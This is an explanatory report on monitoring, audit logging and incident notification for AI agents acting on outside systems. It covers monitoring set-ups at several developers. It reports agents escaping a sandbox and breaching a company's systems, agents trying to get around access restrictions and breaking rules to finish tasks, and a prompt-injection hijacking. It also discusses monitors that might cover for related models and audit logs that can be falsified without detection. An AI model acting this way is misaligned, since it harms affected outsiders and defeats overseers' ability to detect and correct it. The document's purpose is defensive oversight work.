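# Monitoring, logging and notification duties for autonomous AI agents that act on external systems

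## What monitoring, logging and notification mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model run in software that lets it choose and carry out actions toward a goal. Companies use agents to write and run code, search the web, fill in forms and move data between services, often for long stretches with nobody watching each step. Many of these actions reach computers on the open internet, so an agent can enter or alter a system without the owner's consent. Monitoring is watching an agent's actions closely enough to notice when this happens. Logging is keeping records that people can later use to establish what happened, and notification is telling the organisation whose system the agent touched. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts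 AI models and datasets. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the monitoring that OpenAI has since put in place.

In this report, the operator is the organisation that runs the agent, whether or not it developed the model. The affected party is a person or organisation outside the operator whose system, data or site the agent touched without permission.

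### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in software called a harness, which passes the model's requests to other programs and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, describes the harness as the part that supplies the agent loop and the execution logic.

The software developer Simon Willison gives a small example in *How coding agents work*. The harness first sends the model instructions, which include a description of a weather function and how to request it. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs one line of text naming the function and the city. The harness extracts that line, runs the function, adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which can then answer the user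 or request another function. Each such request is a tool call. An agent is this loop repeated, sometimes thousands of times, until the model stops requesting tools.

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states, "The model never runs anything." The model requests tool calls, and the harness executes them. An operator can therefore add a check while the harness holds a request, before it takes effect. This is review before execution, and it can stop a tool call. Review after execution looks at actions already taken, so it can only raise an alert or limit further harm.

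Models also keep no memory between steps. Willison explains that the software has to replay the whole conversation to the model each time. The harness therefore already holds a running copy of the text that led to each action. That text usually includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

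The most powerful tools, though, run whatever code the model writes, so a single tool call may start a script that contacts a hundred servers while the harness records only one line in its log.

### Three audiences, three words

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in use and describes the common terminology as nascent. Computer security has a narrower division that is more useful for agents that act on other people's systems. The logging architecture that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued for federal agencies in August 2026 has two goals, to detect suspicious activity in near-real time and to reconstruct events after a compromise (Help Net Security, *CISA's logging guidance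 works beyond government*, 2026). Monitoring serves detection and needs speed. Reconstruction needs an audit log, a record kept so that someone other than the agent can later establish what happened. Completeness and protection against tampering matter more for this log than speed. The same data can serve both purposes, but CISA warns that a fully connected log source may still be useless in an incident because the data arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary.

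The words for telling people need more care, because an operator can tell one audience and leave the others in the dark:

- Notification goes to the affected party.
- Reporting goes to a public authority.
- Disclosure goes to the public.

If a company publishes a frank account of an incident but doesn't contact the firm whose server its agent entered, it has disclosed the incident but not notified the firm. A confidential filing with a regulator is a report, and the firm may never hear of it. Official documents use these terms inconsistently. The slides of a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a "formal notification" to a designated government body. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security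 Agency (NSA) and CISA, gave each audience a separate practice but used the headings "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.

An authority wants to know about causes and patterns across the industry, while the affected party mostly wants to know which account and file were involved, and when. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing the affected party only the parts of a record that cover the action involving that party, the claimed basis for it, the responsible provider and the remedy. That is a sensible minimum for privacy, but a company checking whether an intruder left anything behind may well need more.

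### Five records of one action

Suppose a consultancy runs an agent to compile freight prices from public sources. On a public code-sharing page, the agent finds a password that a freight company's employee posted by mistake. It uses the password to log in to the company's file server, reads a price list and puts the figures into its report, without damaging anything. This simple case can show where evidence of an agent's action ends up.

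| Record | Who controls it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's transcript | Operator, or the vendor that hosts the agent | The task, the text the agent read, its written reasoning, its requests | Whether the written reasoning was the real cause |
| Harness log | Operator, or the vendor that hosts the agent | Each tool call, its result and time, and any rule applied to it | Everything a program did once the call had started it |
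| Host machine | Operator or its cloud supplier | Programs started, files written, connections opened | Whether the task allowed any of it |
| Network | Operator or its cloud supplier | Destination, time and amount of data | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Receiving system | Affected party or its supplier | Which account logged in and what it read or changed | That an AI agent was using the account, and why |

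In the freight case, the transcript contains the consultancy's instruction to use public sources, the text of the page containing the password, and perhaps a sentence of reasoning that the price list is probably on the server. Of the five records, only the transcript bears directly on the agent's purpose, but it also depends most on the model's own words. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence.

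The harness log has an entry for the login and the download. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on what makes it possible to reconstruct an agent's conduct, lists what a good entry contains: the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, a timestamp and the policy decision, meaning whether a rule allowed or blocked the call. Here the entry would show that at 14:02 run 7 sent a download command with a password in it and that no rule blocked it.

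On the host machine, the operating system's records show a download program starting at 14:02, a connection to an outside address and a new two-megabyte file, all of which look like ordinary work. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* points out that agents can stay within normal system parameters while exceeding the bounds of their task, which is why host and network monitoring built to catch known attack patterns tends to miss them. The network record shows even less, only that the consultancy's gateway connected to the freight company's address and received two megabytes. If the traffic was encrypted, neither the password nor the file's name appears, and if forty agents share the gateway, the record doesn't show which one made the connection.

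Finally, the freight company's server recorded that an employee's account logged in from an unfamiliar address and read the price list. This record is the best evidence that the access succeeded and of what the agent reached. It doesn't show that an AI agent, a consultancy or a research task was involved, so the freight company's staff will see what looks like a stolen password, which is accurate in a sense.

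An auditor can trust some of these records much more than others. The operator, or a vendor working for it, controls everything except the server's log, and an agent with broad access to its own machine might be able to alter the records there. In their October practices, the agencies therefore ask operators to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, the National Law Review reports. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) goes further and requires a claim that a log is complete to be backed by a test against a record the agent does not write. The receiving system's log is the obvious choice, provided that the stolen account could not edit it. But the agencies' list of layers to monitor covers only the model, the harness, the host and the network. Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that it leaves out the accounts, access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent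 acts. The objection is fair from the affected party's side, but the gap is hard for an operator to close alone because a laboratory cannot monitor a stranger's server.

Joining the records requires matching times and an identifier that appears in all of them. The consultancy has a run number and the freight company has an internet address, and neither is much use to the other company until the two share their records. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, observe that log data sits with different actors who do not share it. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a missing log, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Participants in NIST's May workshop raised this as an obstacle to forensic work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. *Auditable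 Agents* offers no built-in way to recover a record that is missing altogether, so the investigator then depends on outside evidence.

### From the action to the notice

The time until the freight company hears from the consultancy is the sum of four delays:

time to notification = detecting + attributing + deciding + finding the contact

Detecting ends when someone at the consultancy notices that an agent did something it should not have. Attributing means establishing which agent, run and operator the action came from, and whose server it reached. Deciding means debating internally whether to tell the freight company and what to tell it. Then somebody has to find a person at the freight company who will read and understand the message.

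With invented numbers, the case might run as follows. The consultancy reviews trajectories once a week and notices after 7 days. It spends 2 days matching the download to a run and identifying the server's owner, and its lawyers and managers take another 12. Its message goes to a general enquiries address and takes 3 days to reach a security engineer, which brings the total to 24 days. If excellent monitoring let the consultancy notice within minutes, the freight company would still wait 17 days.

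Monitoring can greatly shorten the time it takes to detect an incident. In September 2026, according to Business Today, a model reached the live internet during training, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. Logging shortens the time it takes to attribute an incident, since an investigator has little left to work out when each outgoing connection has a run number attached. Neither does much to speed up the decision to notify, which requires written criteria for when to notify and a named person who can approve the message without a meeting. According to the NIST workshop slides, reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, and a hasty notification can be wrong about what the agent took. An operator can lessen this problem by sending a short first message and correcting it later.

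Policy also has to cover how the operator and the affected party can reach each other. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification. Such terms help an AI vendor's customers but not the freight company, which has no contract with the consultancy. The agencies' practices call for operators to open channels for reports from affected third parties, which matters when the affected party notices first and has to find the operator. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies in a self-check whether their response plan covers a breach by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. This is harder to answer when a stranger runs the agent, because the freight company has only an address, which may well belong to a cloud supplier.

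How the delays divide up in practice is unclear. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 and found a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to public disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. That median doesn't break the delay into stages, and some affected parties may have heard much sooner than the public. A 70-day delay is still long enough to put evidence at risk. TechRadar's contributor gives 90 days as a typical retention period for audit logs, after which the line on the freight company's server would be gone. The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, according to Help Net Security.

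### Departure, misuse and hijacking

In the freight case, the agent departed from its instructions, which limited it to public sources. If the consultant who set the task had pasted in the password and told the agent to use it, the incident would instead have been misuse by the user. If the code-sharing page had contained hidden instructions for any visiting agent to log in and copy the files, the agent would have been hijacked through prompt injection. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a real hijacking from 2025, in which instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract credentials.

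The freight company's log would contain the same line in all three versions, but the consultancy's duties would differ. After a departure, the fault lies in the consultancy's own model, instructions or controls, and it has to check whether other agents of the same kind have done the same thing. After misuse, it has to deal with the person responsible, which may mean closing an account and preserving evidence for the police. After a hijacking, the consultancy is a victim too, and it also needs to notify the host of the hostile page, which is still online.

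Official guidance has begun to make these distinctions. The US agencies limit the term "control incident" to significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A footnote treats prompt injection as an instruction, so an agent hijacked that way falls outside the definition. A malicious user presumably counts as an "adversarial source" too, though the definition does not mention users. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering a two-part revision of its general guidance on incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

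Vague instructions make incidents harder to classify. If the consultancy had asked only for freight prices, without mentioning sources, one could argue that the agent did as it was told. The agencies' definition addresses this by covering implicit limits as well as explicit ones, but somebody must then judge which limits were implied. A reviewer can tell a hijacking from a departure only if the transcript includes everything the agent read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks developers to log how retrieved information influences an agent's decisions, along with its inputs and tool calls.

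Reading such a transcript properly can take days. Whichever version is true, the freight company has to change the password and check what else the account could access, so the consultancy has little reason to wait until it knows before sending the first message.

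## Recording tool use for audit: proposals and standards, 2024 to 2026

Researchers proposed keeping records of agents' actions well before the incidents of 2026. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued that society needs to know who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They assessed three ways of finding out: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring that flags problems, and activity logs that investigators can consult afterwards.

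### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An identifier can be as simple as a header, a line of extra information that the operator attaches to a request the agent sends to an online service. Chan and colleagues pair the identifier with an "agent card", which might list the user, the developer, the deployer and the tools the agent can reach. If people complained about an agent running a financial scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. In the freight case, a header naming the consultancy and run 7 would have spared the freight company most of the work of finding out whom to call. But it would have helped only if the file server's software had kept the header, and a careless or dishonest operator can leave it out.

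In the same paper, monitoring does not depend on stored logs. A messaging app, for example, can delete harmful messages as soon as a filter catches them, without storing anyone's chats. By 2024, some cloud providers offered certain customers language models with live abuse checks and no lasting logs. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Such arrangements protect privacy, but live checks can catch only what looks wrong at the time. They would probably miss a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only over many decisions, so Chan and colleagues expect that some logs will have to be kept long after the agent stops running. If the consultancy had kept only 72-hour logs, the records of more than half the week's runs would have been deleted before its weekly review.

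Under the paper's proposal, deployers and tool providers would both keep logs, because the deployer can see how a tool affects the agent and the provider can see what the agent does to the tool. When someone downloads a model and runs it without a deployer, the deployer's logs are missing. For large deployments of this kind, the paper suggests a role for companies that rent out computing power, which could at least notice the scale. It presents all of these measures as options for further study, not immediate adoption.

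*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers what an incident report could feasibly include, such as an agent identifier where one exists, and who should respond when the agent runs on a person's own computer. It also proposes rollbacks, which would void an agent's actions. A rollback might work well for a mistaken payment, but not for a price list that the consultancy has already read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifiers must distinguish individual instances of an agent, since a model's name doesn't show which of forty copies sharing a gateway took an action. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard yet covers the full life of a delegation, in which a person gives authority to an agent and the agent may pass it on.

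Much of what engineers have built since 2024 concerns the logs.

### The record of one tool call

An auditor should be able to tell from the record of a tool call who did what to which system, on whose authority and with what result. For the freight company's price list, a good record might contain these entries, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14 September 2026, started 14:02:17 UTC, ended 14:02:21 |
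| Agent and run | Price-research agent, instance 18 of 40, run 7, call 212 |
| Responsible person or team | The consultant who set the task; market research team |
| Credential used | Password for a freight company employee's account, taken from a public page in call 209; not issued to the consultancy |
| Target | The freight company's file server, with its internet address |
| Arguments | Download command and path of the price list, with the password masked |
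| Result | Success: one file, 2 MB, with a fingerprint of its contents |
| Approval | None requested; no rule blocked the call |
| Parent agent | None; the consultant started the run |

The credential entry is the most useful one here because "Not issued to the consultancy" is enough to trigger an alarm without anyone reading the agent's reasoning. The harness could fill in the origin automatically by searching the run's earlier results for the password before masking it.

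The arguments passed to a tool are also important to record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses the term "effect-setting" for arguments that determine what an action does, such as the recipient of an email. Without them, a log entry for a download would show only that the agent used its download tool, which it probably did hundreds of times that day.

The approval field is easy to get wrong. The same paper describes an invented case in which an agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues permissions had no grant covering the email. The confirmation shows that someone or something triggered a button in the interface, but not that a person authorised this attachment for this recipient, which the firm's policy required. A useful approval entry therefore names the approver, the exact arguments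 and the system that recorded the approval. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the request that the agent then sends. Even a perfect approval is limited when an agent acts on outsiders' systems, because the consultant cannot consent on the freight company's behalf.

The parent field is empty in the freight case, but it would matter if a coordinating agent had found the password and told another agent to fetch the file. The second agent's log would contain an ordinary instruction to download a file from a server, with a working password. The restriction to public sources would appear only in the coordinator's log, and an investigator without the parent field might never look there.

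### What the standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its operations. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for tool calls. The April 2026 version requires only the kind of operation, plus an error type if the call fails. It recommends including the tool's name and, where available, the call's identifier. Arguments and results are opt-in and carry a warning about sensitive information.

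The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, approaches the matter from the side of permissions. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply existing standards for identity and access to agents. An IETF working group adopted their draft, and a successor had replaced it by September 2026. The March text from the IETF (2026) requires audit events to record seven things:

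- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier for matching entries
- any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

These requirements bind only software that claims to follow the draft. They create no legal duty.

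Set against the record above, the two look like this:

| Field | OpenTelemetry tool-call span | IETF draft, minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Standard | Required |
| Agent and run | Run through linked spans; agent on a separate span | Required |
| Responsible person or team | Missing | User or system, when present |
| Credential used | Missing | Missing |
| Target | Tool name, recommended | Resource or tool, required |
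| Arguments | Opt-in | Missing |
| Result | Opt-in; error type if the call fails | Missing |
| Approval | Missing | Decision required, human approver not |
| Parent agent | Through linked spans | Missing |

An operator that followed both OpenTelemetry and the IETF draft, with every optional field switched on, would still have no standard place to record the credential, which the freight company would ask about first. Some of the gaps reflect what each was designed for. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, describes OpenTelemetry's spans and commercial tracing platforms such as LangSmith, Braintrust and Langfuse as tools for debugging and monitoring. A developer fixing a slow agent has little need to know which team is responsible for it. The IETF draft is concerned with accountability, but its audit log covers authorisation decisions. An agent that finds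 a password on a public page can use it without contacting the operator's authorisation server, so there may be no decision to log.

According to a draft audit architecture proposed at the IETF, existing mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not consistently record who delegated what to whom. Under the proposal, each participant would write its own records, pass the audit context along with each request, and optionally lodge evidence with an independent third party. This would suit the freight case well if servers run by strangers took part.

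These proposals and standards are still changing. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry first recorded each message of a conversation as a separate event but stopped because the events flooded the logs. One release also renamed the field for the model's provider, so anyone comparing logs from before and after it has to match the old name to the new one. The project moved its generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Formal standards are a little further along. In late September, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* listed the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, as awaiting approval.

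Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its 2025 specification lets a tool's server send log messages with a severity level to the agent's software, but leaves their content to the server. These messages help with diagnosis but make a poor audit log, because two servers may describe the same action differently. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry added conventions for the protocol in version 1.39, which give operators a more uniform record of calls made through it. The protocol also lets an agent pause and ask its user for confirmation. Under the IETF draft, that confirmation doesn't count as authorisation until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant.

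Companies that sell AI services also keep audit logs for their customers. Microsoft Purview, for example, logs interactions with Microsoft's Copilot assistants, as *Agent Flight Recorder* notes. A log of interactions with an assistant may not include every command that an agent ran as a result, so customers should check what each entry records.

Public documentation gives outsiders limited help in comparing products. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers published plenty about what their agents can do but little about safety and risk management. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents under six headings, including safety and "autonomy & control", but none is specifically for record-keeping. It still finds no clear answers to basic questions, similar to those Chan and colleagues began with, about who develops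 the most impactful agents and in which fields people use them.

### What a chain of hashes proves

A complete record is worth little if someone can quietly rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different one. The log stores with each record r_i a hash computed from that record and the previous hash:

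h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

The sign || means joining the two pieces of text end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

Suppose the consultancy's log has three records, and someone later edits the second to read "downloaded public tariff". The hashes below are invented and four characters long, whereas those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

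| Record as first written | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r_1: 14:01, read code-sharing page | a41f | a41f |
| r_2: 14:02, downloaded price list | 7c02 | 19b6 |
| r_3: 14:05, wrote report | e95d | 53ea |

The edit changes h_2, which also changes h_3 because h_3 is calculated from h_2. If the editor leaves the stored hashes alone, verification fails at the second record. If the editor replaces them with the recomputed ones, the forged log passes verification unless someone outside the editor's reach already holds e95d.

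For that reason *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions from a separate machine, makes the latest hash available for operators to store elsewhere. It suggests using a storage service that refuses to overwrite files or a transparency log, which is an append-only log that outsiders can check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds trusted timestamping services and shared ledgers as options, and advises keeping sensitive records themselves off any blockchain. An operator can deposit the hash without disclosing the log. Someone editing the log can still change anything recorded after the last deposited hash, so hourly deposits leave up to an hour of records open to change.

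Depositing the last hash with an outside party does not reveal an action that the harness never recorded. If the harness had skipped r_2, the log would have contained r_1 and r_3, with h_2 = H(h_1 || r_3). That chain is valid, so the outside party would have received a valid last hash.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding harness aider, then made aider write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. It found none, and neither did a model from another vendor that repeated the examination.

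Records can unintentionally omit actions an agent attempted. The research harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked again and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or one similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The rejected calls never took effect, so no outsider was harmed. But the record would have misled an auditor about what the agent had tried to do, because it showed no sign that anything was missing.

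Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. The researchers got better results with a ledger outside the harness that recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and what the harness did to its environment. A program then checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. On a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the program detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, though it comes from small coding tasks in a sandbox. If the same operator runs both the harness and the ledger, auditors still have to trust that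 operator.

A second record also needs an agent identifier. In another part of the email case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email some other way, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can establish that the fourth email exists but not who sent it.

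### The cost of keeping everything

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each making 2,000 tool calls a day, with a record of 20 kB per call:

1,000 × 2,000 × 20 kB = 40 GB a day

40 GB × 180 days = 7.2 TB

At an assumed price of 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, storing 7.2 TB costs $144 a month. A poorly designed log might save the whole conversation again with every call. At 400 kB per call, the same company would accumulate 144 TB and pay $2,880 a month. Saving each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids this duplication. Even $2,880 a month is modest for a company with 1,000 agents, so the price of raw storage is a weak reason for not keeping records. Searching the records and paying people to read them will probably cost more.

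Privacy and secrecy are good reasons to limit logging. If an agent handles somebody's email, files and purchases, its logs record much of that person's life, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse such logs for surveillance. Agents may be easier to watch than people, since all their actions pass through a deployer. If an agent can open files containing personal information, its logs may count as personal data under European law. Business customers often insist that a provider retain no data, because they have trade secrets to protect.

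Logs can also expose credentials to thieves. The IETF draft describes an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and uses it for a new transaction. It recommends logging the token's identifier or hash instead. In the freight case, an unmasked argument field would have stored a working password for as long as the log existed.

If the consultancy's log stores the full result of every tool call, it contains a copy of the freight company's price list. The freight company, as the affected party, wants proof of what the agent took, and presumably also wants the consultancy to stop holding the list. Logging the file's name, size and hash instead of its contents would largely meet both wishes, because the freight company can compute the hash of its own file and compare.

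OpenTelemetry's conventions favour privacy by default. Under them, software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because of cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. This default is reasonable for a debugging tool, but an operator that never changes it will have the times and tool names of calls to examine after an incident, and not their contents.

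One way to keep more of a log without exposing all of it is to erase the contents and leave the hash chain intact. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers the decision taken and a fingerprint of the content, and the encrypted content is stored alongside. After the retention period, the software deletes the encrypted content, records the deletion in the chain and leaves the rest, so the log still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that the system allowed a certain call on a certain day, but can no longer read what was in it. A fingerprint can still expose a weak password if it is a plain hash, because anyone can test guesses against it. A keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute, prevents this.

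Another answer is to restrict access. Chan and colleagues would vary how many records each party can see, and in how much detail. A researcher might get only statistics, while an investigator with a compelling reason could get identifiable records of one user, perhaps after a third party has approved the request. For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing contents separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers can then investigate a slow agent without reading anybody's email. The contents still exist, however, so a court may order their disclosure or an intruder may steal them.

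An operator can also keep different parts of each record for different periods. Suppose 1 kB of each 20 kB record holds the time, identifiers, target, decision and hashes, and the other 19 kB holds contents. Keeping the small part for two years takes 1.46 TB, and keeping the contents for 90 days takes 3.42 TB. The total of 4.88 TB is less than the 7.2 TB needed to keep full records for 180 days, and the small part is kept about four times as long.

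The shorter period is difficult to choose. The median delay in Manifold's count was 70 days, so deleting contents after 30 days would often destroy them before anyone outside knew to ask for them. Ninety days is safer but leaves little time for a slow investigation. The operator therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for a run as soon as an alert or complaint arrives, and the person who reads the general enquiries inbox has to know about this option.

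## The first monitors of agents at work, to July 2026

A large developer's agents produce far more logs than its staff can read. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using AI models, called monitors, to do most of the reading. A monitor reads an agent's trajectory and flags anything suspicious for a person to examine. The early monitors covered agents that the companies' own employees used, mainly for coding, and nearly all of these monitors reviewed actions after the agent had taken them.

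### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it had been running for five months on its internal coding agents. These agents are a sensitive case because they can access some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to change that code. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI built the monitor on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor received the full conversation, including the instructions, the agent's chain of thought, and every tool call and its result. In the freight case, that would be the transcript and much of the harness log, but not the records of the host machine or the network.

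The monitor looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. It gave each case a category and a severity level and alerted staff, who could investigate. OpenAI intended the highest level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently and covertly pursues a goal of its own. Moderate alerts went to both the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. People saw only the interactions that the monitor flagged, so most employees did not have a colleague read their sessions.

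The review happened within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. If an agent entered the freight company's server in the first hour of a six-hour session, the alert might come more than five hours later. OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they took effect.

Over the five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, roughly seven a day, and many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system. One alert concerned an agent that repeatedly tried to get around an access restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. The change made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

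No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. How reassuring this is depends on how many such cases the monitor would have caught. By a common rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in N independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For a monitor that catches a fraction r of cases, the limit becomes

rate < 3 / (N × r)

Among 10 million trajectories, there would be at most about three cases of scheming if the monitor caught 90% of cases, but there could be 300 if it caught only 1%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use.

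OpenAI had some evidence that the monitor worked, since it had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others. But *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects. Zero alerts is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's agents were not scheming openly and often, but weak evidence about anything rare or well hidden.

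It is even less informative about outsiders. The top of the scale was for an agent with serious motives of its own. The agent that logged in to the freight company's system was only trying to finish its price comparison, so the monitor would presumably have rated the login as moderate at most, though the freight company would still consider it a break-in.

### Coverage and delay at other developers

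Anthropic had been reviewing its agents in a similar way, but it checked only a sample of their work. In a February 2026 risk report, it described using Claude Opus 4.5 to monitor its coding agent, Claude Code. Some employees had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet protect well enough. By April, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company had two monitors built on a newer model. One covered only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also covered the text the agent received, but for a smaller sample.

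Much less information is available about other developers. GovAI knew of no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published anything about such monitoring. Google and Meta shared non-public information about theirs with the evaluation organisation METR in early 2026, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In June, Google DeepMind gave a few figures. It had built an internal prototype that reviewed what coding agents had done and sent suspicious cases to people, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026).

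| Developer and date | Coverage | Time of review | What people examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | After execution | Summaries and about 20 transcripts a week |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Over 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Within 30 minutes of completion | Suspicious cases, including about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months |
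| Anthropic, April 2026 | Agents' reasoning and replies in the most common harnesses, for most internal users; samples elsewhere | After execution | About 50 trajectories a week |
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | About one million coding tasks in total | After execution | Suspicious cases |

The percentages are hard to compare. Anthropic's 10% in February is a share of individual edits and commands, but at each check the monitor also received all the earlier actions in the trajectory. In April, the second monitor checked a quarter of the steps in which agents in the most common harnesses used tools to act. If it chose them at random, a trajectory with eight such steps would have a 90% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.75^8 = 0.90). Each check covers only what came before it, so coverage is less than full but much more than 25%. For other agents that used tools, the sample was only 0.2%.

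OpenAI's 30 minutes is the only figure in the table that an outsider could use to estimate the time to notification, and it leaves out the time people take to read an alert and decide what it means. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection, and the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.

All these companies used models to check other models, often closely related ones. A person quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) warns that oversight breaks down if a monitor protects another model by not flagging its failures. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the models that monitored its training and scored its automated tests. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. They also set up small tests in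 which a model might overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. It did not, though Anthropic says the tests were probably not very realistic.

Google DeepMind attributed most of its monitoring flags to agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it. OpenAI similarly said it had seen agents break rules to finish a task, but no evidence of motives beyond the task.

### Why most alerts are false

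Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million trajectories and 100 of them are bad, meaning that an agent did something a person ought to know about. The monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 90% = 90 true alerts

9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

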